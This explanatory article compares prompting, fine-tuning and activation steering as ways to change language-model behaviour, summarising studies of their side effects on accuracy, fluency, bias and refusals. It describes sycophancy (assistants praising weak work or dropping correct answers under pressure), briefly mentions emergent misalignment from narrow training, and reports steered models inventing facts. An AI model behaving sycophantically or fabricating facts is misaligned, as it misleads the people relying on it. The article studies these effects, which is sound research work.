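# Side effects of prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering in language models

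## Three ways to change a model's behaviour, and what counts as a side effect

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training gives it habits as well as knowledge, such as how readily it agrees, when it refuses and what tone it takes. People can change these habits in three main ways. Prompting changes what the model reads. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes the numbers stored inside it. Activation steering alters the numbers the model computes while it runs.

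Each method can also have side effects, which are any changes outside the intended target, whether harmful or beneficial. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer, and the models began to make more factual errors. The differences between the three methods are easiest to see by looking at how a model produces text.

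### From tokens to text

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to a few thousand entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most open models. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on the current position alone. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as a plain sum:

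new h = old h + attention's addition + feed-forward addition

This running total h is the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel between the parts of the model, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

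Prompting changes the input text, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and steering changes its activations. The weights are the matrices inside the layers. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every user. The activations are the vectors that the model computes from a particular text, including the residual stream.

Chat assistants tend to give way to the user, praising weak work or dropping a correct answer when someone objects. Researchers call this sycophancy. To illustrate all three methods, suppose a developer wants to reduce it.

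### Prompting

The simplest method is to add an instruction to the system prompt, the text that a chat model receives before the user's first message. The instruction might tell the assistant to put accuracy first and to change its answer only when the user gives a reason. The developer can also add a few short example conversations in which an assistant keeps its answer when challenged, and let the model continue the pattern. Changing behaviour through examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. In both cases, attention carries information from the added tokens' vectors to later positions, which changes the residual stream before the reply begins.

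Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tried the instruction on eight current models in September 2026. A simulated user pressed each model for a favoured answer over a ten-turn conversation. With a system prompt that put accuracy first, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6-Astra. But in a separate set of conversations, failures to acknowledge the user's feelings properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini and from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6-Astra. The prompt had partly asked for this by also setting a neutral tone, but a three-sentence prompt about accuracy raised the same failures in three of four assistants. A prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth did better, cutting Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% with no rise in coldness, though Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned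 that prompt by hand against their own scoring rules.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training on new data and replaces W with W + ΔW. The change then applies in every conversation, whatever the prompt.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example answers and gradually adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. For the running example, these would be conversations in which the assistant politely keeps a correct answer. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of an example answer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards replies that the second scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the second model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

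For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a common size in models of about 8 billion parameters, a full ΔW has about 16.8 million entries. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W frozen and learns ΔW as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, where B has 4,096 rows and r columns and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 8, the value Ibrahim and colleagues used for their four open models, B and A together have 65,536 entries, about 0.4% of the full count. LoRA restricts the form of the change to each matrix but not which behaviours the change can affect, because every token of every conversation still passes through the altered matrix.

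Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used DPO to teach four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to keep a correct answer when a user objects without giving evidence. They then checked whether the models would still correct a wrong answer when given real evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, training reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers by 32.9 percentage points. It also reduced how often the model corrected wrong answers by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on how the evidence was framed, and lowered its accuracy on plain questions by 7.1 points. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training method improved all three measures. Qwen3-8B rarely gave in to objections before training, but gave in more often afterwards on all four datasets. Because training did not have its intended effect on Qwen3-8B,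 this result doesn't show what side effects successful training would have had.

### Activation steering

Steering changes the model's activations rather than its prompt or weights. While the model generates text, steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

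The commonest way to find v is to take a difference of means, and Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out the version that many later researchers copy:

1. Write pairs of prompts that match except for the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues took multiple-choice questions and ended one copy with the letter of the sycophantic answer, the other copy with the letter of its opposite.
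2. Run both copies through the model and record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of that letter.
3. Subtract one recording from the other within each pair, and average the differences over all pairs. The average is v.
4. When the model answers a new question, add αv at the same layer, at every position after the user's prompt.

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take three questions, each with a frank and a deferential answer, and these invented recordings:

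| Question | Frank answer | Deferential answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 4) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The differences add up to (6, 3), so their mean is v = (2, 1). Suppose the stream is at (1, 3) during a new reply. Steering with α = 1 moves it to (3, 4), and α = 2 moves it to (5, 5). Steering with α = −1 moves it to (−1, 2), towards deference.

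Now suppose that later layers use the first number to set how readily the model contradicts people, and the second to set how curt it sounds. At α = 2, the first rises by 4 and the second by 2. The increase in curtness is unintended, and it occurs because the frank answers in the pairs were also curter on average. Averaging cancels differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but it keeps consistent ones like this.

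The choice of contrast matters because, as *THESIS-MoE* (2026) points out, a vector built from two different answers may represent the answer itself as well as the sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) avoids this by contrasting the same question with and without a user's wrong suggestion, and reading the stream before the model answers.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built a disagree-minus-agree vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added it at layer 8. To separate sycophancy from honest opinion, Buchan put both sides of each topic to the model, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, steering at α = 2 cut agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Agreement had started at similar levels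 in the two groups, 93% and 96%, so the vector mainly reduced sycophantic agreement but was not specific to it.

Steering strengths do not carry over from one experiment to another. Buchan's coefficient of 2 multiplies a raw difference of means. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) scales its vectors to length one, and then needs coefficients of 2,000 on a Gemma model and 200 on a Qwen model. A value of α therefore means little unless the model, layer and vector length are also given.

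### What else might move

Warmth naturally goes with deference, and it also seems to be tied to lower accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style and fine-tuned five models on them, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. After two passes through the data, the models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 11 points more often when the user had stated a false belief.

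Making a model less sycophantic does not necessarily make it refuse more harmful requests. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested this on Qwen3.5 base models with 2 to 35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on sycophantic answers while adding a sycophancy vector to the activations, so that training would build less sycophancy into the weights, and removed the vector before testing. In the 35-billion-parameter model, sycophancy was 62% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers. Refusals of direct harmful requests rose by 2.1% in that model but fell in the 2-billion-parameter model.

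Changes in answer length are easy to overlook. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models wrote an average of 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models. Shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but length explained little of the loss of accuracy, since the increase in errors was still 7.0 points with length held constant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats sycophancy and length as statistically associated in general. Buchan saw no systematic change in length up to α = 2.

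### Efficacy, breadth and persistence

Three quantities make such results comparable. Efficacy is how much the target behaviour changes. Breadth is how many other behaviours change, and by how much, at a given efficacy. Persistence is how long a change lasts.

The words "at a given efficacy" matter. A feeble prompt will disturb less than a strong vector simply because it does less, and it would be wrong to credit the prompt with precision. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, deal with this by running each adjustable method at several strengths. At each one they score how clearly the target concept shows in the replies, and separately compute a side effect for every other measure:

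side effect = score of the unchanged model − score of the changed model

Losses are recorded as positive numbers and gains as negative ones. The result depends on how many other behaviours researchers measure, and that number is growing. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracks 67 behaviours.

Whether a change counts as a side effect also depends on how researchers state the target. Buchan's target was deference to the user, so doubting that the Earth is round counts as a side effect. If the target had been "agree less", the same doubt would count as success. Researchers have to state the target precisely before the test, or they can relabel an awkward result afterwards.

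Persistence can mean that a change holds through a long conversation, remains after the intervention is removed, or survives later training. Authors do not always mean the same one. Wang and colleagues call an effect persistent if it remains after they remove the vector, and make no claim about prolonged use or further training.

### Three kinds of side effect

Some side effects are losses of ability or fluency. At α = 4, fewer than 68% of the replies in Buchan's experiment were still valid. A model that produces garbled text also agrees with its user less often, so someone who counted only agreements would wrongly conclude that the model had become less sycophantic. Researchers therefore need to check coherence, meaning whether an answer is fluent and addresses the question, before interpreting any change as a change of values.

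A shift in related traits can leave ability intact. The warm models, for example, did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their extra errors came in open-ended answers. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those models mostly kept or improved their accuracy. Fine-tuning itself therefore probably didn't cause the extra errors, though the warm and cold texts may have differed in more than warmth.

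The widest kind of side effect is a general change of character, where behaviour shifts in areas with no visible connection to the target. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data, such as insecure computer code, produces broadly harmful behaviour. This kind is not sharply separate from side effects on related traits. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that ready-made vectors for critical roles, each computed as the difference between the model's activations in that role and in its usual character, reduce sycophancy about as well as a vector built for that purpose. If sycophancy depends partly on which character the model is playing, changing it may also change the character.

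### Cost, locality and reversibility

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rated the methods on eight criteria, including specificity, which is how little a change affects other behaviours. The ratings summarise earlier literature, and Ostermann and colleagues call them "indicative rather than definitive".

| Method | Cost | Specificity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
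| Prompting and in-context examples | No training, few or no examples | Mixed | Good |
| Full fine-tuning and RLHF | Heavy computing, much data | Poor | Poor |
| LoRA | Lighter computing, often as much data | Mixed | Good |
| Difference-of-means steering | No training, roughly 80 to 100 prompt pairs | Good | Good |

The difference in computing time can be small. For Llama 2 7B, Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector, and ten minutes on two to fine-tune on 1,000 examples. Full fine-tuning rates poorly on reversibility because it is hard to switch off in a running system, but a developer who has kept the original weights can always load them again. LoRA is easy to undo only while the added matrices stay separate from W. After a steering vector is switched off, the sentences that the model wrote under its influence remain in the conversation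 as part of the model's input.

The specificity rating needs the most caution. Steering is rated "good" largely because scores on a broad knowledge test fell by only 2 to 4% when researchers applied a vector. Such a test can detect lost ability, but not a new reluctance to agree that the Earth is round. Prompting is rated "mixed" for a different reason, which is that small changes of wording meant to improve one thing can alter something else. Ratings based on such different evidence cannot establish which method has the fewest side effects. That would require applying all three methods to the same model, with the same target, and measuring the same list of other behaviours each time.

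## Side-by-side tests of the three methods

Several research groups have tested prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same model with the same target. Their results are easy to misread when some methods achieve the target better than others. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, when they tried to make models talk about a given topic, such as carrots, whatever the user asked. They applied three kinds of steering to four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests.

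When steering got the base versions to write about the topic, it also damaged their writing. One model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. The instruction-tuned versions stayed near the top of the fluency scale because steering had almost no effect on them, and they hardly mentioned the topic.

To avoid this, researchers can look for settings at which the methods are equally effective, or run each method at many strengths and plot side effects against effectiveness.

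### Three methods at the same success rate

The closest match comes from a study of emotional tone. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sound angry, joyful, afraid and so on. GPT-4o labelled the emotion in the model's open-ended answers, and the success rate was the share of answers with the intended one. Three of their settings ended up within about a percentage point of each other:

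| Method | Success in open answers | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Success in multiple-choice self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | – | 5.0 | 4.7 | – |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 | 46.7% |
| Difference-of-means vector at two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 | 98.6% |

When the three methods were equally successful at producing the intended tone, the instruction reduced coherence by 0.1 points, fine-tuning by 0.4 and steering by 0.9. Their self-report results still differed, as the last column shows. When the model had to pick its current emotion from a list, the fine-tuned version chose the intended one less than half the time. Which method counts as efficient therefore depends on whether tone or self-report defines the target.

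Stronger steering could achieve a higher success rate than any prompt, but it made the output less fluent. Adding a vector at all layers reached 92.4% success, compared with 87.3% for the best prompt with examples. Fluency fell to 2.4 with this steering, compared with 4.6 for the prompt. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat a fluency score below 4 as a sign that the model is broken rather than expressing emotion.

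They also found side effects beyond writing quality. Joy made models less careful about privacy and easier to mislead with false premises. Anger raised toxicity but made models less likely to leak information.

### AxBench and its single score

Most larger comparisons follow a template that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set out. The target is a concept, for example the Golden Gate Bridge. The model receives an ordinary instruction that has nothing to do with it, and the answer should work the concept in. A second language model then scores the answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept is there, whether the answer is relevant to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

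overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, below its ordinary average of 1.67. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0.

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each steering method, they chose the best strength on half of the test instructions and measured the result on the other half. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA 0.615 and difference-of-means steering 0.239. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but they tested it only on the smaller model with 20 concepts.

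These scores combine efficacy with side effects. A model that never mentions the bridge gets 0, and so does a model that writes nothing but "bridge". Readers can't tell from 0.239 alone whether steering had too little effect or did too much damage to the output. Wu and colleagues also plotted the component scores separately, and relevance fell steadily as strength rose for every steering method.

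A low score can also come from a badly chosen vector. AxBench took some of its vectors from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activations into thousands of features. Those vectors averaged only 0.165. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and name the features, and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. So part of the gap between steering and the other methods came from poorly chosen vectors.

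### SteerScope: side effects plotted against efficacy

In October 2026 Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, which measures efficacy and side effects separately. They reused AxBench's 500 concepts and the same two Gemma-2 models, and compared 23 methods: 19 forms of steering, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Of the 15 metrics, one measures efficacy, eleven measure side effects, and three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data.

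The eleven side-effect metrics include relevance and fluency, as in AxBench. Others come from standard tests of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, exact instruction-following and truthfulness. Two more measure social bias, and the last two measure how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

For each metric, Yang and colleagues subtract the changed model's score from the unchanged model's, or the other way round where a lower score is better. They divide the difference by the width of the metric's scale and average the results:

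composite side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) ÷ 11

For example, a relevance loss of 0.484 on the two-point scale is 0.242 of the range and adds 0.022 to the composite. A composite of 0.10 means the eleven metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their range.

Running a steering method at up to 14 strengths gives a curve, with efficacy on the horizontal axis and the composite on the vertical. The curve usually rises to the right. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength setting in this test, so each is a single point. On both models, no steering method's curve passed below and to the right of prompting's point, so none beat prompting outright by producing more of the concept with less damage.

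Steering could still raise the concept score more than the prompt did, but with side effects, so this result does not show that prompting is best. A-PSR, a steering method, raised the score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Very weak steering sometimes improved off-target scores. On the 2B model, some vectors slightly raised accuracy on the knowledge test. When Yang and colleagues reversed those vectors, the gain disappeared or became a loss, so the gains depended on the vector's direction and were not just the effect of any small disturbance.

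A-PSR is itself an imitation of prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations on the same text with and without a steering prompt. They saw that the prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method lets the strength vary:

new h = h + α · λ(h) · v

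Here λ(h) is a number computed from the current activation, and it can be zero. A-PSR learns a λ and a v for every layer, so that the steered model behaves as if it had been given the prompt. In SteerScope, A-PSR increased the target concept more than any other steering method did on both models.

### What a point of the target costs

One of SteerScope's tables shows the trade-off for the 2B model. It lists each method's gain in the target concept and loss of relevance, both on two-point scales, at the strength that gave the method its best overall score. Dividing the loss by the gain shows roughly how much relevance is lost for each point gained in the concept. The last column repeats the division for instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

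| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Loss ÷ gain | Loss ÷ gain, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Difference-of-means steering | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.84 | 1.96 |

Prompting lowered the relevance score by about an eighth of a point for every point it added to the concept score, while the ordinary steering vector lowered it by more than four fifths of a point.

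The ratio is only a rough guide because it assumes that relevance falls in proportion to the gain in concept score. It can't show that difference-of-means steering at a higher strength would have gained 0.94 and lost 0.80. In AxBench, relevance kept falling as strength rose, but at the earlier layers the concept score rose and then fell again. Comparing methods with similar gains avoids this problem and gives better evidence for prompting than the ratios do. RePS, a steering method that learns its vector from preferred and rejected replies, gained 0.919, almost as much as prompting, but lost 0.479 of relevance, more than four times as much as prompting did. LoRA gained 13% more than prompting and lost 2.7 times as much.

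The ratio also covers just one side effect. Fluency fell by 0.014 with prompting, 0.028 with LoRA and 0.068 with A-PSR, but by 0.260 with the difference-of-means vector.

Some of the lost relevance comes from the target concept itself. An answer about tax returns that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is less relevant than one that doesn't, whichever method the developer used. The template behind the prompts even includes an instruction to use the concept where it "seems out of context". Every method might lose less relevance in a test with a target that fits the conversation, such as honesty or patience.

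The wording of the prompt matters about as much as the choice of method. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the prompts in the table, one for each concept. Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even if it made no sense. On the 2B model, this fixed prompt had a ratio of 0.40, worse than LoRA or A-PSR. On the 9B model, it gained 1.453 in efficacy and lost 0.514 in relevance. A-PSR, a steering method, gained almost as much (1.410) and lost only 0.198 in relevance, but it also reduced fluency somewhat, which the fixed prompt did not. The tailored prompts lost far less relevance relative to their gain, at 0.038 for 1.084.

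In other languages, the concept mostly appeared as strongly as in English, but relevance losses were larger for 11 of the 13 methods with a usable effect on the 2B model. Testing only in English would therefore have underestimated the side effects of most methods. The difference-of-means vector kept its small concept gain (0.309 against 0.314), while its relevance loss rose from 0.265 to 0.606. Full fine-tuning lost the same amount of relevance as in English, but its concept gain fell to 0.877. All of these figures are relative to the unchanged model in the same language, so they don't simply reflect weaker Korean or Chinese.

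### Weights, judges and small samples

SteerScope's main finding depends on an average that weights side effects equally, but there is no obvious reason why refusing harmless requests should count as much as failing at mathematics. Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters by drawing a million random sets of weights for the eleven metrics and counting how often another method beat prompting on both efficacy and side effects. No method did when the weights were nearly equal. When every combination of weights was equally likely, prompting stayed unbeaten in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. These figures dropped to 88.6% and 92.1% when most of the weight was on a few metrics, so someone who cares about only one or two side effects could reasonably choose another method.

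Equal weights also let gains cancel losses, so a method that improved truthfulness and damaged mathematics by the same amount would show no net change in the composite score. The separate metrics rank the methods in different orders, and the ranking by refusal rate on harmless requests agrees least with the others.

GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for concept, relevance and fluency. Wu and colleagues compared this judge with five people and found that its scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as well as the people's scores correlated with each other (0.57). That is good enough for averages over thousands of answers, but small differences between methods could come from the judge's biases. Relevance may be the least reliable of the three scores. Macocco and colleagues compared a different judge with human ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.78 for the concept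 and 0.62 for fluency, but only 0.46 for following the instruction, because the judge scored vague answers higher than people did.

The figures for full fine-tuning are the least reliable. Running it on all 500 concepts would have taken too much compute, so Yang and colleagues used 20. Only 13 of those appear in the 2B comparison above, compared with 50 concepts for every other method.

### Personality traits

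In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) targeted the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality. These are closer to character than topics like bridges and carrots. They compared examples in the prompt, LoRA and difference-of-means steering on Gemma-2-2B. An automatic classifier scored the targeted trait from 0 to 1, and they measured knowledge with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. In each cell below, the first number is the gain in the trait and the second is the change in MMLU accuracy, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

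| Trait | Examples in the prompt | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.91, −0.06 | +0.78, 0.00 | +0.64, −0.14 |
| Agreeableness | +0.50, −0.07 | +0.97, −0.13 | +0.44, −0.45 |
| Neuroticism | +0.97, −0.08 | +0.95, −0.15 | +0.50, −0.25 |
| Openness | +0.24, −0.07 | +0.21, −0.09 | +0.10, −0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.81, −0.07 | +0.78, +0.01 | +0.29, −0.43 |

In Handa and colleagues' comparison, examples in the prompt produced a larger gain than LoRA fine-tuning in four of the five traits. The average loss on MMLU was nearly the same, 0.070 with examples and 0.072 with LoRA, although LoRA's losses varied much more from trait to trait. Steering had the smallest gain for every trait and the largest loss for four of them. These results don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning gives the strongest traits but consistently reduces ability more, with steering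 in between.

For agreeableness, examples and steering had similar efficacy, at 0.50 and 0.44, but steering reduced accuracy by 0.45, more than six times as much as examples did. Guessing on a four-option test gives an accuracy of 0.25, so steering pushed the model below chance unless it started at 0.70 or higher. That suggests the model stopped giving usable answers rather than losing knowledge.

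The comparison was also slightly uneven. Steering used pairs of answers, one high in the trait and one low, with the low ones written by GPT-4.1 Mini, while prompting and LoRA used only the high ones. Handa and colleagues chose each steering strength, from 100 to 250 on unit-length vectors, by how well it produced the trait, so the selection did not favour weaker steering. Each MMLU score comes from a single run of 350 questions, so differences of a few points are hard to distinguish from chance. The large losses from steering are well outside that margin, but most differences between prompting with examples and LoRA are within it.

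The main table has no steering results for the second model, Llama-3-8B, so the steering losses may be particular to Gemma. Examples and LoRA both left Llama's knowledge almost untouched, with no loss above 0.04. But LoRA had a side effect that the knowledge scores didn't show. On a test of social bias, which scores answers to ambiguous questions about people, it shifted Llama towards stereotyped answers for all five traits, by 4.7 to 16.4 points. With examples, the shift ranged from −2.4 to +13.1 points. On Gemma, examples shifted the same score by at most 7.3 points, LoRA by up to 22.3 and steering by up to 29.7, in both directions.

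A later study of the same traits, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), found that an explicit description of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode a steering vector. It presents fine-tuning as more reliable for broad changes. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tests a much wider range of behaviours, 50 in all, from personality traits to impressions of public figures. However, it used GPT-4 for prompting and Llama 3.1 8B for the other two methods, so any advantage for prompting could be due to the model rather than the method.

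### Auto Steer against a plain request

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, turns a description such as "be funny" into a steering edit. It generates contrasting examples, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that separate them, and sets new values for those features. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared Auto Steer with putting the same description in the prompt. They used 14 styles, 171 MMLU questions and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked the models to write out their reasoning before each answer so that a judge could score its style and coherence.

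The 8B model answered 66% of the questions correctly with the prompt and 46% with Auto Steer. Its coherence score was 4.62 out of 5 with the prompt and 2.24 with Auto Steer. The 70B model answered 87% correctly with the prompt and 73% with Auto Steer. Some styles reduced accuracy much more than the average. Steering the 8B model to be "educational" cut accuracy to 24.7%, and steering it to be funny cut it to 32.2%. Part of the drop came from answers that weren't in the required format, which Sprejer and colleagues counted as wrong.

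The methods were far from equally effective, though. On the 70B model, the prompt barely raised the style score, from 3.089 to 3.108 on a five-point scale, while Auto Steer raised it to 3.571. The prompt showed no side effects there, but it also had almost no effect on style, much like the steering vectors that instruction-tuned models did not respond to. Some style scores also had little room to rise, since ordinary answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 for sounding professional.

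On the 8B model, combining the prompt with Auto Steer gave a higher style score than Auto Steer alone (3.86 against 3.34) and higher accuracy (53% against 46%). If a stronger style itself damaged the answers, the combination should have been less accurate. So on this model at least, much of the damage came from the way Auto Steer altered the activations. The 70B results fit either explanation, because the combination produced both a weaker style and less damage than Auto Steer alone.

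### Steering the tone of a summary

Steering looks considerably better in a study of summaries. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) made difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, each from 100 pairs of texts. They tested the vectors on 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, which summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers.

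On the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, news summaries written with a neutral prompt had an average sentiment of −0.08, on a scale where positive numbers mean a positive tone. A prompt asking for optimism raised it to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. On the 8B Llama model, the quality scores for sentiment steering hardly changed between strengths of −1.5 and 1.5. The comparison is approximate because the models differ, but it suggests that steering does little harm to quality when it shifts sentiment about as much as a prompt does, and that problems start with larger shifts.

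Above strength 2, quality fell in every model. First the summaries began to include invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At higher strengths they broke down into repeated words. The invented facts are more worrying because the text still reads well. Braun and colleagues measured quality partly by perplexity, which is based on how predictable the text is to another model, but Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and judged fluency. Endless repetition, for example, is very predictable and so scores well on perplexity. A simple count of the different words in a text tracked fluency much better, with a correlation of 0.81. Braun and colleagues did include a similar measure of repetition, but neither it nor perplexity can detect invented facts in fluent text.

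Prompts had a negligible effect on quality. In small models they gave weaker control than steering, but in larger models the two were about equal. Using both together worked better than either alone. On Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus steering at strength 0.5 shifted sentiment as far as steering alone did at about 1.5. The combination also had side effects. On one Qwen model, at strengths above 1, it reduced the match with reference summaries more than steering alone did.

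Most steering vectors did not change the other measured properties of the summaries. The exception was the toxicity vector, which also made the tone more negative, although the vector for negative tone did not make summaries toxic. However, only four properties were measured, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports that steering one behaviour often shifts many others among the 67 it measures.

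### Adding a topic, removing a habit

Prompting has done well largely in tests that add something to the text. Macocco and colleagues instead tried to reduce toxicity in models' replies to prompts designed to provoke it. The ranking reversed, and all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or LoRA fine-tuning did. The study used only simple prompts, and a more carefully developed one might have closed the gap. Still, a developer who wants to reduce a behaviour such as sycophancy can't assume that the ranking from AxBench and SteerScope applies.

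Those two benchmarks also provide little evidence about values. Their concepts come from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues describe as leaning towards particular words and missing higher-level ideas. Emotions and personality traits are closer to character, but none of these comparisons changed one of the basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security or benevolence, and measured the effect on the others.

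The tests are also limited in model size. Among the comparisons that include fine-tuning, only the one by Banayeeanzade and colleagues went above 14 billion parameters, and it found the same broad pattern on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as on the 8B one. In the Auto Steer and summary studies, steering degraded larger models less. With Auto Steer, accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than with the prompt on the 8B Llama, and 13.5 points lower on the 70B. But prompting also improves with size. Between the 2B and 9B Gemma models in AxBench, its overall score rose from about 0.71 to 1.07, while difference-of-means steering stayed at 0.24.

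## How prompts and examples change behaviour beyond what they ask for

Prompting had small side effects in most of the side-by-side tests, but those prompts were mainly instructions. A prompt can also contain examples. An instruction specifies the target, such as a formal tone, and side effects arise when the model has learned to associate that target with other things. With examples, the model has to infer what they have in common, and it may infer something broader than the developer meant. Eight rash answers about money could illustrate either rash financial advice or a reckless character.

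*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* describes this as contextual inference. A language model predicts text partly by inferring what kind of writer produced it, so behaviour earlier in a conversation can change the character the assistant takes on.

### Plain instructions

Models asked to make a text harder to read tend to make it more formal as well. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured such effects in rewriting tasks. They used fixed formulas to score each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A request is then a move between two points in a four-dimensional space.

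Two dimensions are enough to show how the measures work. Suppose a text scores 0.3 on difficulty and 0.3 on formality. The user wants to raise difficulty to 0.7 and leave formality alone, but the rewrite scores 0.6 on both. Chang and colleagues split the error into two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ distance requested = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25

orthogonality = error at right angles to the request ÷ distance moved = 0.3 ÷ 0.42 = 0.71

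Larger models were better calibrated, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects, measured as orthogonality, improved much less. Even the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.718.

That figure overstates how often models change something the user didn't mention. The requests in the main test named three attributes, and changing those three in the wrong proportions also counts as orthogonal movement. In a simpler test, with one attribute to change and one to leave alone, Llama-3.1-8B had an average orthogonality of only 0.147. This lower figure is partly an artefact too, because the model returned the text unchanged, and so without side effects, in 13.2% of cases.

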